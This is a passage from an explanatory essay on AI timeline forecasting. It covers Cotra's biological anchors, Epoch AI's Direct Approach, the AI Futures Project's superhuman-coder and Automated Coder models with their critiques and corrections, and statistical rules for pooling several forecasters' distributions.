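Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. A model that writes and tests code might also not need to learn new skills quickly, which made short horizons more plausible. She added an anchor for simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain. She had also underestimated, by nearly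 a factor of ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

The revised forecast gives almost a 4% chance per year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1% per year in the 2040s. She expected spending on training runs to be so high by then that companies would struggle to keep increasing it quickly.

Even the revised median now looks late to many people in the field. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her growth assumptions with figures from Epoch AI. She expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Her forecasts for spending and computing prices were fairly close. Her large error was in algorithms, which she assumed would improve about 1.3-fold a year and which improved about threefold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the median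 moved to 2030.

The anchors give a rough check on this. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective computation would have reached about 10^29 operations by 2026. That is above the lifetime anchor's median but about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's. Effective computation would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031.

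That date assumes that algorithms can keep improving. Cotra limited their improvement to three orders of magnitude on the medium-horizon anchor. At threefold a year, they would reach that limit after a little over six years, or around now. If her limit were right, growth would then come only from spending and cheaper chips, and the date would move to about 2035. So anyone who corrects her rate of algorithmic progress also has to reconsider her limit. Neither date accounts for the possibility that money runs out.

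### Arbitrary anchors and judged weights

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason why the computation used by brains or by evolution should predict what AI needs, and he expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky answered that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will build transformative AI and how closely its arrival will follow the compute estimates.

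He had already granted much more to other skeptics in an earlier Cold Takes post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. There he accepts most of the specific weaknesses people have pointed out, but defends the method as a way to set rough limits on when transformative AI is likely. On this reading, the evolution anchor matters a great deal because it is supposed to be near the upper limit.

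One concern about the evolutionary anchor is that it may not be an anchor at all, because it counts the operations in animals' brains but leaves out the computation needed to simulate their environment. That computation is small for a model that learns from stored text or a simple video game, but it might be enormous for a rerun of evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) used a different method, based on thermodynamics, to estimate the brains' computation at 2 to 6 × 10^40 operations. That is within a factor of five of Cotra's 10^41, but it doesn't settle the objection about the environment.

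The dispute has little effect on the median, because the evolution anchor adds almost no probability before 2050. If a forecaster moved the anchor's entire 10% weight to "none", the probability of transformative AI by 2100 would fall by only about five percentage points.

The choice of weights may also matter less than it seems. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result, because the lower and higher anchors roughly cancel out. One early reviewer dropped the genome anchor and gave more weight to short and medium horizons, and his median was still around 2055, but he also expected lower spending and extra obstacles. Alexander can't tell whether the anchors averaged out because the method is sound or because Cotra was lucky.

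Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's dates were too late, because either deep learning would succeed sooner than she thought or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander finds that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026, but he thinks the argument has held up because deep learning is succeeding sooner than Cotra thought.

### A fixed growth rate

Cotra's estimates of the computing power required spanned many orders of magnitude, but she gave each growth input a single path. She wrote that she had spent the least time on one of these inputs, algorithmic progress. In her main source, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not directly optimize for a task that nobody had yet achieved. Later research found that algorithms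 improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains. For leading AI systems, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved every seven or eight months.

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought. His modified model, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, had a median arrival date of 2036. He also thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated rates of progress as known numbers. The blogger Nostalgebraist had similarly complained that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two loosely estimated inputs.

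A forecaster can include uncertainty about growth by giving the available computation a spread of its own. If the logarithm of effective computation in a given year is normal with center c and spread τ, and the requirement has center μ and spread σ, then

P(R ≤ C) = Φ((c − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)).

Suppose the growth rate in the invented example is uncertain, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. After n years, τ is 0.2n. The probability by 2036 falls only from 49% to 48%, but the probability by 2050 falls from 90% to 80% because the uncertainty accumulates. Allowing for uncertainty can't make up for a poor central estimate, since the probability by 2036 would be 85% if growth in the example were really one order of magnitude a year.

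### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that replaces the anchors with a single distribution over the computing power required. It uses the Direct Approach, which estimates how much computation it would take for a language model to write text that readers can't tell from an expert's.

A model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts each token of text, a token being a word or part of one. Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as models grow:

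L = E + A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the part that no model can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. The other two terms measure how far the model's writing still is from human writing. They shrink as developers use more computation, so a judge has to read more text before she can tell the two apart.

Epoch AI chose writing scientific papers as its transformative task. It drew the length of text a judge would have to read from a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens and a median of about 21,000, several times the length of an average paper. Epoch also guessed that human judges need more text than an ideal statistical detector, with a median of 53 times as much. At those two medians, the model has to fool an ideal detector for only about 400 tokens.

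The method gives a rough upper bound, since somebody may find a way to automate research that takes less computing power than imitating human text. Epoch AI therefore moved the distribution toward 10^25 operations, the size of the largest training run at the time, by reducing every distance from that point, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths. A requirement of 10^32, for example, becomes 10^30. It also lowered the probability of levels already reached, based on how many years developers had spent at each scale without producing transformative AI. This reduction is gradual, with no fixed cutoff.

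Each simulated run then draws a requirement T along with rates of growth and limits. Transformative AI arrives in the first year when

A · I · F > T,

where A is now the gain from better algorithms since the starting year, I is investment in dollars and F is operations per dollar. The share of runs that have met this condition by a given year is the forecast.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
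| 10% chance by | 2031 | 2025 |
| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2029 |
| Chance by 2100 | almost 80% | 91% |

The forecasts differ in both the computing power required and the growth rates, so the gap between them can't be attributed to using one distribution instead of several. Epoch AI started from an estimate that computer vision algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year, which is much closer than Cotra's figure to what has happened since.

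With a single distribution, the forecaster doesn't have to weight unrelated analogies, but she still has to use judgment. Epoch AI calls the 53-fold factor, which has an 85th percentile of 290, perhaps the most subjective of its inputs. Its model also gives no weight to the possibility that imitating human text is not enough. In the 9% of runs without transformative AI by 2100, computation never reaches the required amount. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled the results to sum to 1 by 2100, which hid even those runs. The same rescaling, dividing by 0.91, would raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030 from 57% to 63%.

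Epoch AI says its figures are not its overall view of when transformative AI will arrive. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that scaling up language models can't produce transformative AI this century could give Epoch AI's model a weight of 0.7. Her probability of transformative AI by 2030 would then be 40%, and her median arrival date would move from 2029 to sometime between 2030 and 2050.

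## Mixing growth curves and forecasting methods: the AI Futures Project

Epoch AI's simulated runs differ in how much computing power transformative AI needs and how fast the supply grows. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* also varied the kind of curve that progress follows. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Jurkovic used this model to estimate when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. To qualify, the system must also be efficient enough that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. This milestone is somewhat harder to reach than the Automated Coder.

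### The April 2025 model, step by step

The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80% success. Each simulated run starts at 15 minutes, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then draws the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median for that horizon was 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was six weeks. Each run also draws the horizon's current doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

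The run also draws one of three growth curves:

- On the exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. Lifland gave this curve a weight of 0.45 and Jurkovic gave it 0.5.
- On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The weights were 0.45 and 0.4.
- On the subexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before. Both forecasters gave this 0.1.

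The resulting forecast is a mixture with one component for each curve. The dates within each component vary because the required horizon and the doubling time vary.

The model then adds a median of four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about a month because companies have better systems internally than they have released. Finally, it speeds up all three curves to account for AI's help with AI research. In Lifland's median case, AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. With these adjustments, his median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

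The other version starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added the time needed to cross seven gaps between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's median estimates included 18 months to reach longer time horizons, 6 months to work without outside feedback and 6.9 months to become fast and cheap. All seven add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress. His median forecast from this version was December 2028. A team from the forecasting company FutureSearch used the same structure with its own estimates and got 2032.

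Lifland's overall median was 2030 because he also gave weight to factors that neither version of his model included. Mixing the two versions could not have given a median that late, since both gave at least a 50% chance of arrival by December 2028, and the median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its components.

### Why the superexponential curve dominates the early dates

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

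T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, the total is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The curve therefore passes every finite horizon by about the end of 2028.

The table shows how long each curve takes to reach four required horizons, the last of which is infinite. It uses the median doubling time and leaves out the adjustments, including the one for AI's help with research.

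| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10.0 | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 3.1 years | 6.1 years | 14 years |
| 1,200 years (Lifland's 90th percentile) | 23.2 | 3.4 years | 8.7 years | 30 years |
| Infinite | no limit | 3.75 years | never | never |

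Raising the horizon a superhuman coder needs from 10 years to 1,200 delays its forecast arrival by only about four months on the superexponential curve, but by more than two and a half years on the exponential curve.

In a simplified version of Lifland's model, where only the required horizon and the doubling time vary, over his ranges, the superexponential component gives a 45% chance of arrival within 33 months, or by about the end of 2027. The exponential component gives 12% and the subexponential one 4%. After weighting, they contribute 20.2, 5.4 and 0.4 percentage points, for a total of 26%. The superexponential component, with a weight of 0.45, therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the early probability. The full model gave about 55% by the same date, largely because AI's help with research made arrival earlier under every component.

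A Reddit user tested how much the starting point mattered by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The forecast still peaked in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. The peak stayed early because the change adds about 36 doublings, which would take only eight more months on the superexponential curve, compared with 13 more years on the exponential one.

### The critiques and the corrections

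The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, reported the nanosecond test in a long critique in June 2025. He objected that the model gave nearly half its weight to a curve that reaches infinity within a few years from any starting point, and that the authors had given little reason for choosing that curve. They also hadn't allowed for any uncertainty in the 10%. He fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

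The authors answered that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds should start with a much longer doubling time. This answers the nanosecond test well, but it means forecasters have to choose the doubling time and the starting horizon together.

They also defended superexponential growth. An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that long tasks mostly depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-year project may need little improvement to do a two-year one. They now thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability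 above 45%.

However, the argument about infinite horizons doesn't establish when growth will speed up or how quickly. It also depends on how one measures success. METR's horizon is the task length at which AI succeeds a fixed share of the time, so even an AI better than any human would have a finite horizon if it failed more and more often as tasks got longer. Lifland and Jurkovic had acknowledged in their original forecast that such an AI might fail more often on longer tasks.

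The mixture leaves out much of this uncertainty because its superexponential component has only one rate of speed-up. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the limit would be 90 months, and reaching Lifland's median requirement would take 51 months instead of 37. A forecaster who is 45% confident that growth will be faster than exponential should spread that 45% over several curves with different rates of speed-up.

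In May 2025, Lifland added uncertainty about the 10%, as one of several changes that Peter Johnson had suggested or inspired. This moved the median for the time horizon version only one month later. Letting superexponential growth begin at longer horizons, instead of always at the start, added five months. The largest change, which made software progress harder to sustain as researchers use up the easier ideas, added 13 months. Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029.

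Titotal had also found that the model didn't match the forecasters' account of the past. Run backwards to 2022, it gave a research speed multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools had slowed researchers down. Lifland had meant the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, to grow exponentially, but a programming error made the multiplier itself grow exponentially. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06, where the intended method would have given 1.87. Correcting the error moved the median another nine months later, to November 2029. All the corrections together lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

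The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each but rejected titotal's verdict that the model was bad. They said forecasters without models would have to rely on intuition alone, and that models improve when people publish them and others find the mistakes. Titotal thought it was better to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

The two largest corrections, 13 and nine months, concerned how AI research turns effort into progress. This affects every growth curve, so mixing over curves gave no protection against these mistakes. A forecaster who wants some protection needs a mixture component that doesn't depend on the same code.

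### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both versions. It simulates how much computing power and staff the leading AI company has, how productively it uses them for research, and how much AI speeds up that research. These determine the company's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). The model extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires.

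The model now handles the question of growth curves with a single number, d. Each doubling of the time horizon requires d times as much progress in effective compute as the one before, measured in orders of magnitude. Growth is superexponential if d is below 1 and subexponential if d is above 1. At Lifland's median of 0.92, the formula above gives an infinite horizon after 12.5 times the progress that the current doubling requires. At 0.96 it takes 25 times, and at 1 no amount of progress is enough. A small disagreement about d can therefore move the forecast by decades.

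METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing d can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the project's. When Kokotajlo ran a similar test on his own settings, switching to exponential growth moved his date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. A faster doubling time of about four months then brought it back to 2030, so the recent pace of progress mattered nearly as much as the shape of the curve.

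The new model gave much later dates than the old one. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller contribution from AI before coding is fully automated. It attributes about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and including the compute researchers need for experiments.

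In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the horizon the Automated Coder needed, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody knows what the right threshold is, or whether any finite horizon is enough, so the group looked for other ways to set the requirement.

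### Three methods for the Automated Coder

The August 2026 version includes three methods. All of them use the model's simulation of effective compute, but they differ in how they estimate the amount that the Automated Coder requires. One is the time horizon method.

Another uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the quantity to extrapolate is the uplift minus 1. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project gives a simple version of the calculation in which this quantity grows exponentially:

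time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U_required − 1) / (U_now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Time from August 2026 |
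|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 months |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 months |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 months |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |

The threshold matters less than in the time horizon method. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. However, nobody has measured present uplift well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4, but people may overestimate how much their own tools help them.

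Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Kokotajlo assumed that the figure for coding alone would be higher. METR (2026) uses a standard formula from economics that shows why:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of research time spent on coding. If this share is one half and AI helps only with code, code output would have to rise by a factor of 1.7², or about 2.9, to raise research output by a factor of 1.7.

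The doubling time is uncertain too. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model staff used for the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. But the 1.25 was the median among a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so the comparison may be misleading even if each figure is accurate.

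The full model gives a somewhat shorter doubling time as AI gets close to automating all coding tasks and includes changes in the growth of effective compute, rather than extrapolating uplift in a straight line.

The third method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The AI Futures Project fits an exponential curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI's scores on many benchmarks. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, about the number of points gained in a year. The project expected growth to slow soon and chose median rates of five to seven times a year. It then guessed the company's revenue when the Automated Coder arrived. At sixfold annual growth, a guess that is ten times too high makes the forecast date later by more than 15 months.

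A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post trusted the revenue method least of the three, because business pilots and financing deals can raise revenue without any gain in capability. Another pointed out that competition between similar companies can hold revenue down even when their models are very capable. The authors accept that revenue depends on things other than capability, such as how much computing power a company uses to serve its customers, and say they tried to allow for these by judgment.

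### The weights and the forecasts

The authors gave uplift the most weight of the three methods because its threshold is clearer and its growth is closer to exponential in effective compute. A reader who looked up Kokotajlo's forecast on the model's website found a 49.9% weight on uplift, which leaves about half for the other two methods.

For this component, the Automated Coder has a 10% chance of arriving by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. The median is seven months earlier than in the simple calculation.

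Each author then adjusted the mixture for factors outside the model. The table gives their final forecasts for the Automated Coder as of August 2026, assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
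| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's distribution is close to a lognormal. His 10th percentile is about 5 months after mid-August 2026, his median 15 months and his 90th percentile 44 months, so each is about three times as far away as the one before. Lifland's corresponding figures are 10 months, 3.4 years and 44 years. A lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median would have its 90th percentile around 2040, three decades earlier than Lifland's.

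Much of that long tail probably comes from the model itself. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a 90th percentile of 2062 before he made any adjustments. The model allows for growth in computing power, investment and staff to slow. If AI has not automated coding before that happens, the remaining progress may take decades, especially if time horizons or uplift also grow more slowly than expected.

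Lifland then moved his December forecast later, shifting the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He did so because the model might contain mistakes and because AI companies might run short of useful training data. He had made a similar adjustment for mistakes in the AI 2027 model, choosing 2030 when its output was December 2028, and later thought 2030 looked more accurate. He gave the same two reasons in August, but made a smaller allowance for mistakes than he had for the AI 2027 model because the new model was better tested.

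A slow scenario with a modest weight is enough to produce such a tail. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 0.2 to a scenario with a median of 2070, and transformative AI almost certainly arrives before then in her other scenarios. Her 90th percentile would be about 2070.

Halstead's adjustment works similarly. His settings gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he lowered the chances to 60% and 80%. Giving a weight of one eighth to a scenario in which the Automated Coder arrives after 2035 would have about the same effect, changing 70% and 90% to 61% and 79%. He worried about unknown obstacles, and that AI's reasoning and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skills. His caps and floor, described earlier, affect only the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI.

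### Whether agreement between the methods is evidence

With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave nearly the same date. He said they agreed "independently", since he had guessed the parameters without working out the results, and he made his final forecast slightly more confident than the mixture. He also moved it one month earlier because of a fourth comparison, which showed progress at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The project calculated that this pace would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

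If three methods give the same distribution, mixing them with any weights gives that distribution again, so their agreement doesn't make the forecast narrower. A mixture treats the methods as alternatives, only one of which is right. To become more confident because the methods agree, a forecaster has to treat them as separate measurements of the same date, and then it matters whether their errors are independent.

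Suppose that each method's estimate has a standard error s and that any two methods' errors have a correlation ρ. The standard error of their average is

s × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3).

If the errors are independent, this is 0.58s, so the forecaster can be much more confident. If ρ is 0.8, it is 0.93s, and agreement adds very little confidence.

The three methods' dates are probably highly correlated. All three methods use the same simulation of effective compute, so an error in the assumed growth of computing power would move all three dates in the same direction. Halstead points out that the project hadn't updated those inputs since December 2025. The evidence overlaps too, because better coding agents lengthen METR's time horizons, raise engineers' estimates of their own uplift, and bring in revenue.

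The same forecaster also has to choose the uncertain thresholds for the different methods. In December 2025, Kokotajlo described a revenue extrapolation that reached $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. By August the group was instead extrapolating to the revenue it thought a company would have when the Automated Coder arrived. This threshold is more relevant, but it has to be guessed. The group acknowledges that it may have been "subconsciously biased" toward its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

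The comparison with *AI 2027* adds little independent support because largely the same people wrote the scenario and graded its predictions. The result also depends on the assumed pace, and the same method gives early 2028 at a pace of 60% instead of 75%.

Still, the agreement makes it less likely that an error in one data source explains Kokotajlo's early date, because employee surveys, revenue and METR's tests can each be wrong in ways that the others aren't. If one method had given 2045, that would have been a reason to look for a mistake. The agreement is much weaker evidence against errors in the simulation that the methods share, or in Kokotajlo's judgment.

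Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same three methods, yet their final medians are up to 26 months apart. Some of that gap comes from adjustments they made afterwards, but the dates seem to depend more on who chooses the inputs than on which method they use. Estimates from outside forecasters with their own models would therefore be a better test. METR's eight-parameter model is one such test. It gives a date of about 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development, a broader milestone than the Automated Coder.

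## Combining several forecasters into one distribution

Anyone who trusts several forecasters needs a rule for combining their distributions into one. The usual rule is to take a weighted sum, which gives a mixture. Statisticians call this a linear pool when the components are people's forecasts. Other rules average the dates at which the forecasters reach the same probability, or average the odds they give. The rules nearly agree when the forecasts are similar. When the forecasts are far apart, the probability of arrival in the next two years can be forty times as high under one rule as under another.

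### Three rules applied to two forecasters

Suppose forecaster i assigns cumulative probability Fᵢ(t) to transformative AI arriving by date t, and a reader gives her weight wᵢ. The linear pool uses the mixture formula, which takes the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities for each date.

Quantile averaging starts from a probability p, finds the delay Qᵢ(p) at which each forecaster reaches it, and averages the delays:

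Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p).

On a logarithmic scale, it averages the logarithms of the delays instead.

The geometric mean of odds uses the odds of arrival by each date, which are the probability that the milestone has arrived divided by the probability that it hasn't:

F(t) / (1 − F(t)) = [F₁(t) / (1 − F₁(t))]^w₁ × … × [Fₙ(t) / (1 − Fₙ(t))]^wₙ.

In the table, one forecaster holds the Fast distribution from the three-scenario example and the other holds the Slow one. Neither gives any probability to "never", and the reader trusts them equally.

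| | Arrival within 2 years | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Delay over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast forecaster | 25% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 6.5 | under 0.001% |
| Slow forecaster | 0.003% | 17.9 | 50 | 139 | 50% |
| Linear pool | 12.5% | 1.8 | 10.0 | 98 | 25% |
| Quantile averaging, log scale | 0.5% | 5.0 | 12.2 | 30 | 2.2% |
| Quantile averaging, in years | 0.05% | 9.7 | 26.5 | 73 | 21% |
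| Geometric mean of odds | 0.3% | 5.3 | 10.0 | 18 | 0.1% |

Suppose two lognormal delays have medians of 3 and 50 years and spreads of 0.6 and 0.8. Averaging their logarithms gives another lognormal, with a median of 12.2 years (the geometric mean) and a spread of 0.7. Averaging in years gives a median of 26.5 years, because the longer delay dominates. Anyone who averages dates therefore has to say which scale they used.

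The linear pool is the same curve as the earlier forecast with weights of 0.5 on Fast and Slow, so its median is again 10.0 years, in the gap between the two scenarios. The geometric mean of odds has the same median. The two medians always match when there are two equally weighted forecasters, because both rules give 50% when one forecaster's probability is as far above one half as the other's is below it.

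The ranges differ much more than the medians. The geometric mean of odds puts 80% of its probability between 5.3 and 18 years, but the fast forecaster gives that period 17% and the slow one 10%. Quantile averaging on the log scale puts 80% between 5 and 30 years, but the fast forecaster gives that period 20% and the slow one 26%. Either rule would therefore make a reader confident that transformative AI will arrive in a period that both forecasters think unlikely.

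The near-term odds show the same problem. The fast forecaster gives odds of about 1 to 3 on arrival within two years, and the slow one gives about 1 to 35,000. The geometric mean is about 1 to 324, or 0.3%. A linear pool would produce a figure that low only if the reader gave the fast forecaster a weight of 1.2%.

The slow forecaster's odds of 1 to 35,000 come from the left tail of a lognormal curve, not from a direct judgment about AI. She may have chosen that curve for its median and rough width. If she had instead given a 1% chance of arrival within two years, the geometric mean of odds would give 5.5%, while the linear pool would rise only from 12.5% to 13%.

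The rules also differ in how much probability they assign to "never". Suppose one forecaster gives it 30% and the other gives it 0%. The linear pool gives it 15%. Quantile averaging gives it the full 30%, because the average of a finite delay and an infinite one is infinite. The geometric mean of odds gives it 0%, because the second forecaster eventually becomes certain of arrival, which makes her odds, and therefore the mean, infinite.

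### Why a linear pool of good forecasters is too wide

Statisticians have a strong objection to the linear pool. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In 2004 Stephen Hora showed that a linear pool of calibrated forecasters who differ is too spread out to be calibrated. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved a similar result for yes-or-no events in 2010.

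The reason follows from the earlier split of a mixture's variance into two parts. In a linear pool, the part within the components is the weighted average of the forecasters' variances, S, and the part between them, D, measures how far apart the forecasters are. The pool's variance is S + D. Let X be the logarithm of the true delay, μᵢ the mean of forecaster i's distribution for it, and μ the weighted average of the means. Expanding the squares gives the squared error of the average forecast:

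(X − μ)² = w₁(X − μ₁)² + … + wₙ(X − μₙ)² − D.

If the forecasters are calibrated, their squared errors average S, the mean of their variances, over many questions. The squared error of the pool's mean μ then averages S − D, where D is the variance of the forecasters' means, but the pool's variance is S + D. Disagreement therefore widens the pool, even though averaging the forecasters' means makes its center more accurate.

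For example, suppose the logarithm of the delay is the sum of three independent unknowns, each with a variance of 1: how much progress AI still needs, how slowly progress comes, and everything else. One forecaster knows only the amount of progress needed, and the other knows only its pace. Each correctly gives a variance of 2, and D averages 0.5. The linear pool then has an average variance of 2.5, but the squared error of its center averages only 1.5.

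Quantile averaging gives a variance of 2 in this example, which is closer but still too wide. In 2013 Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler showed that averaging quantiles always gives a forecast at least as concentrated as averaging probabilities. The standard deviation of the quantile average can't exceed the weighted average of the forecasters' standard deviations, so its variance can't exceed S, while the linear pool's variance is S plus D.

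A sharper forecast is only better if the forecasters aren't overconfident. Suppose their stated variances average S and their central estimates have variance D, but their squared errors actually average S + 2D. The squared error of the pooled center then averages S + D, which is the variance of the linear pool.

The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. If news multiplies by k every forecaster's odds of arrival by a given date, it multiplies the pooled odds by k too, so the reader gets the same result whether she pools before or after the news. With a linear pool the order matters, unless she also changes the weights. The same was true of truncating components before or after mixing them.

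### When forecasters hold incompatible theories

These results assume that every forecaster is calibrated, but the fast and slow forecasters almost certainly aren't both. Because a squared error can't be negative, D can't average more than S for calibrated forecasters. For this pair, D is 1.98 and S is 0.50. Two calibrated forecasters could disagree that much on an unusual question, but not regularly. It is much more likely that at least one of them has a mistaken theory of how AI will develop.

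If the reader thinks that one of the two theories is right and gives each an even chance, the linear pool matches her beliefs and has the right width. The 12-year median from quantile averaging would require a world that neither theory describes, in which AI automates its own research only somewhat, or needs only part of a missing idea. Such worlds may be possible, but a reader who finds them plausible should add a component for them to the mixture.

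Whether to narrow the pool therefore depends on why the forecasters disagree. In the example with three unknowns, each forecaster had evidence that the other lacked. In AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasters who share evidence but still disagree must be interpreting it differently, so averaging their forecasts doesn't add much information. I think this is a good reason to keep the wider pool.

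Quantile averaging makes more sense when forecasters share a theory and disagree about its inputs. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland nearly fit this case, because all three start from the AI Futures Project's model. Averaging the dates they forecast in August 2026 for the Automated Coder on a log scale gives a 10% chance by February 2027, 50% by October 2028 and 90% by early 2042. The late end is less reliable, since Halstead's and Lifland's long tails partly reflect doubts about the model itself.

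### How AI Impacts pools its surveys

The best-known linear pool of AI forecasts comes from the AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then took the mean of all the curves. In this "equal mixture", as AI Impacts calls it, each of the 1,714 people who answered the 2023 question about high-level machine intelligence had a weight of 1/1,714.

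AI Impacts ran its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The table compares the results, as reported by the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), with those of earlier rounds.

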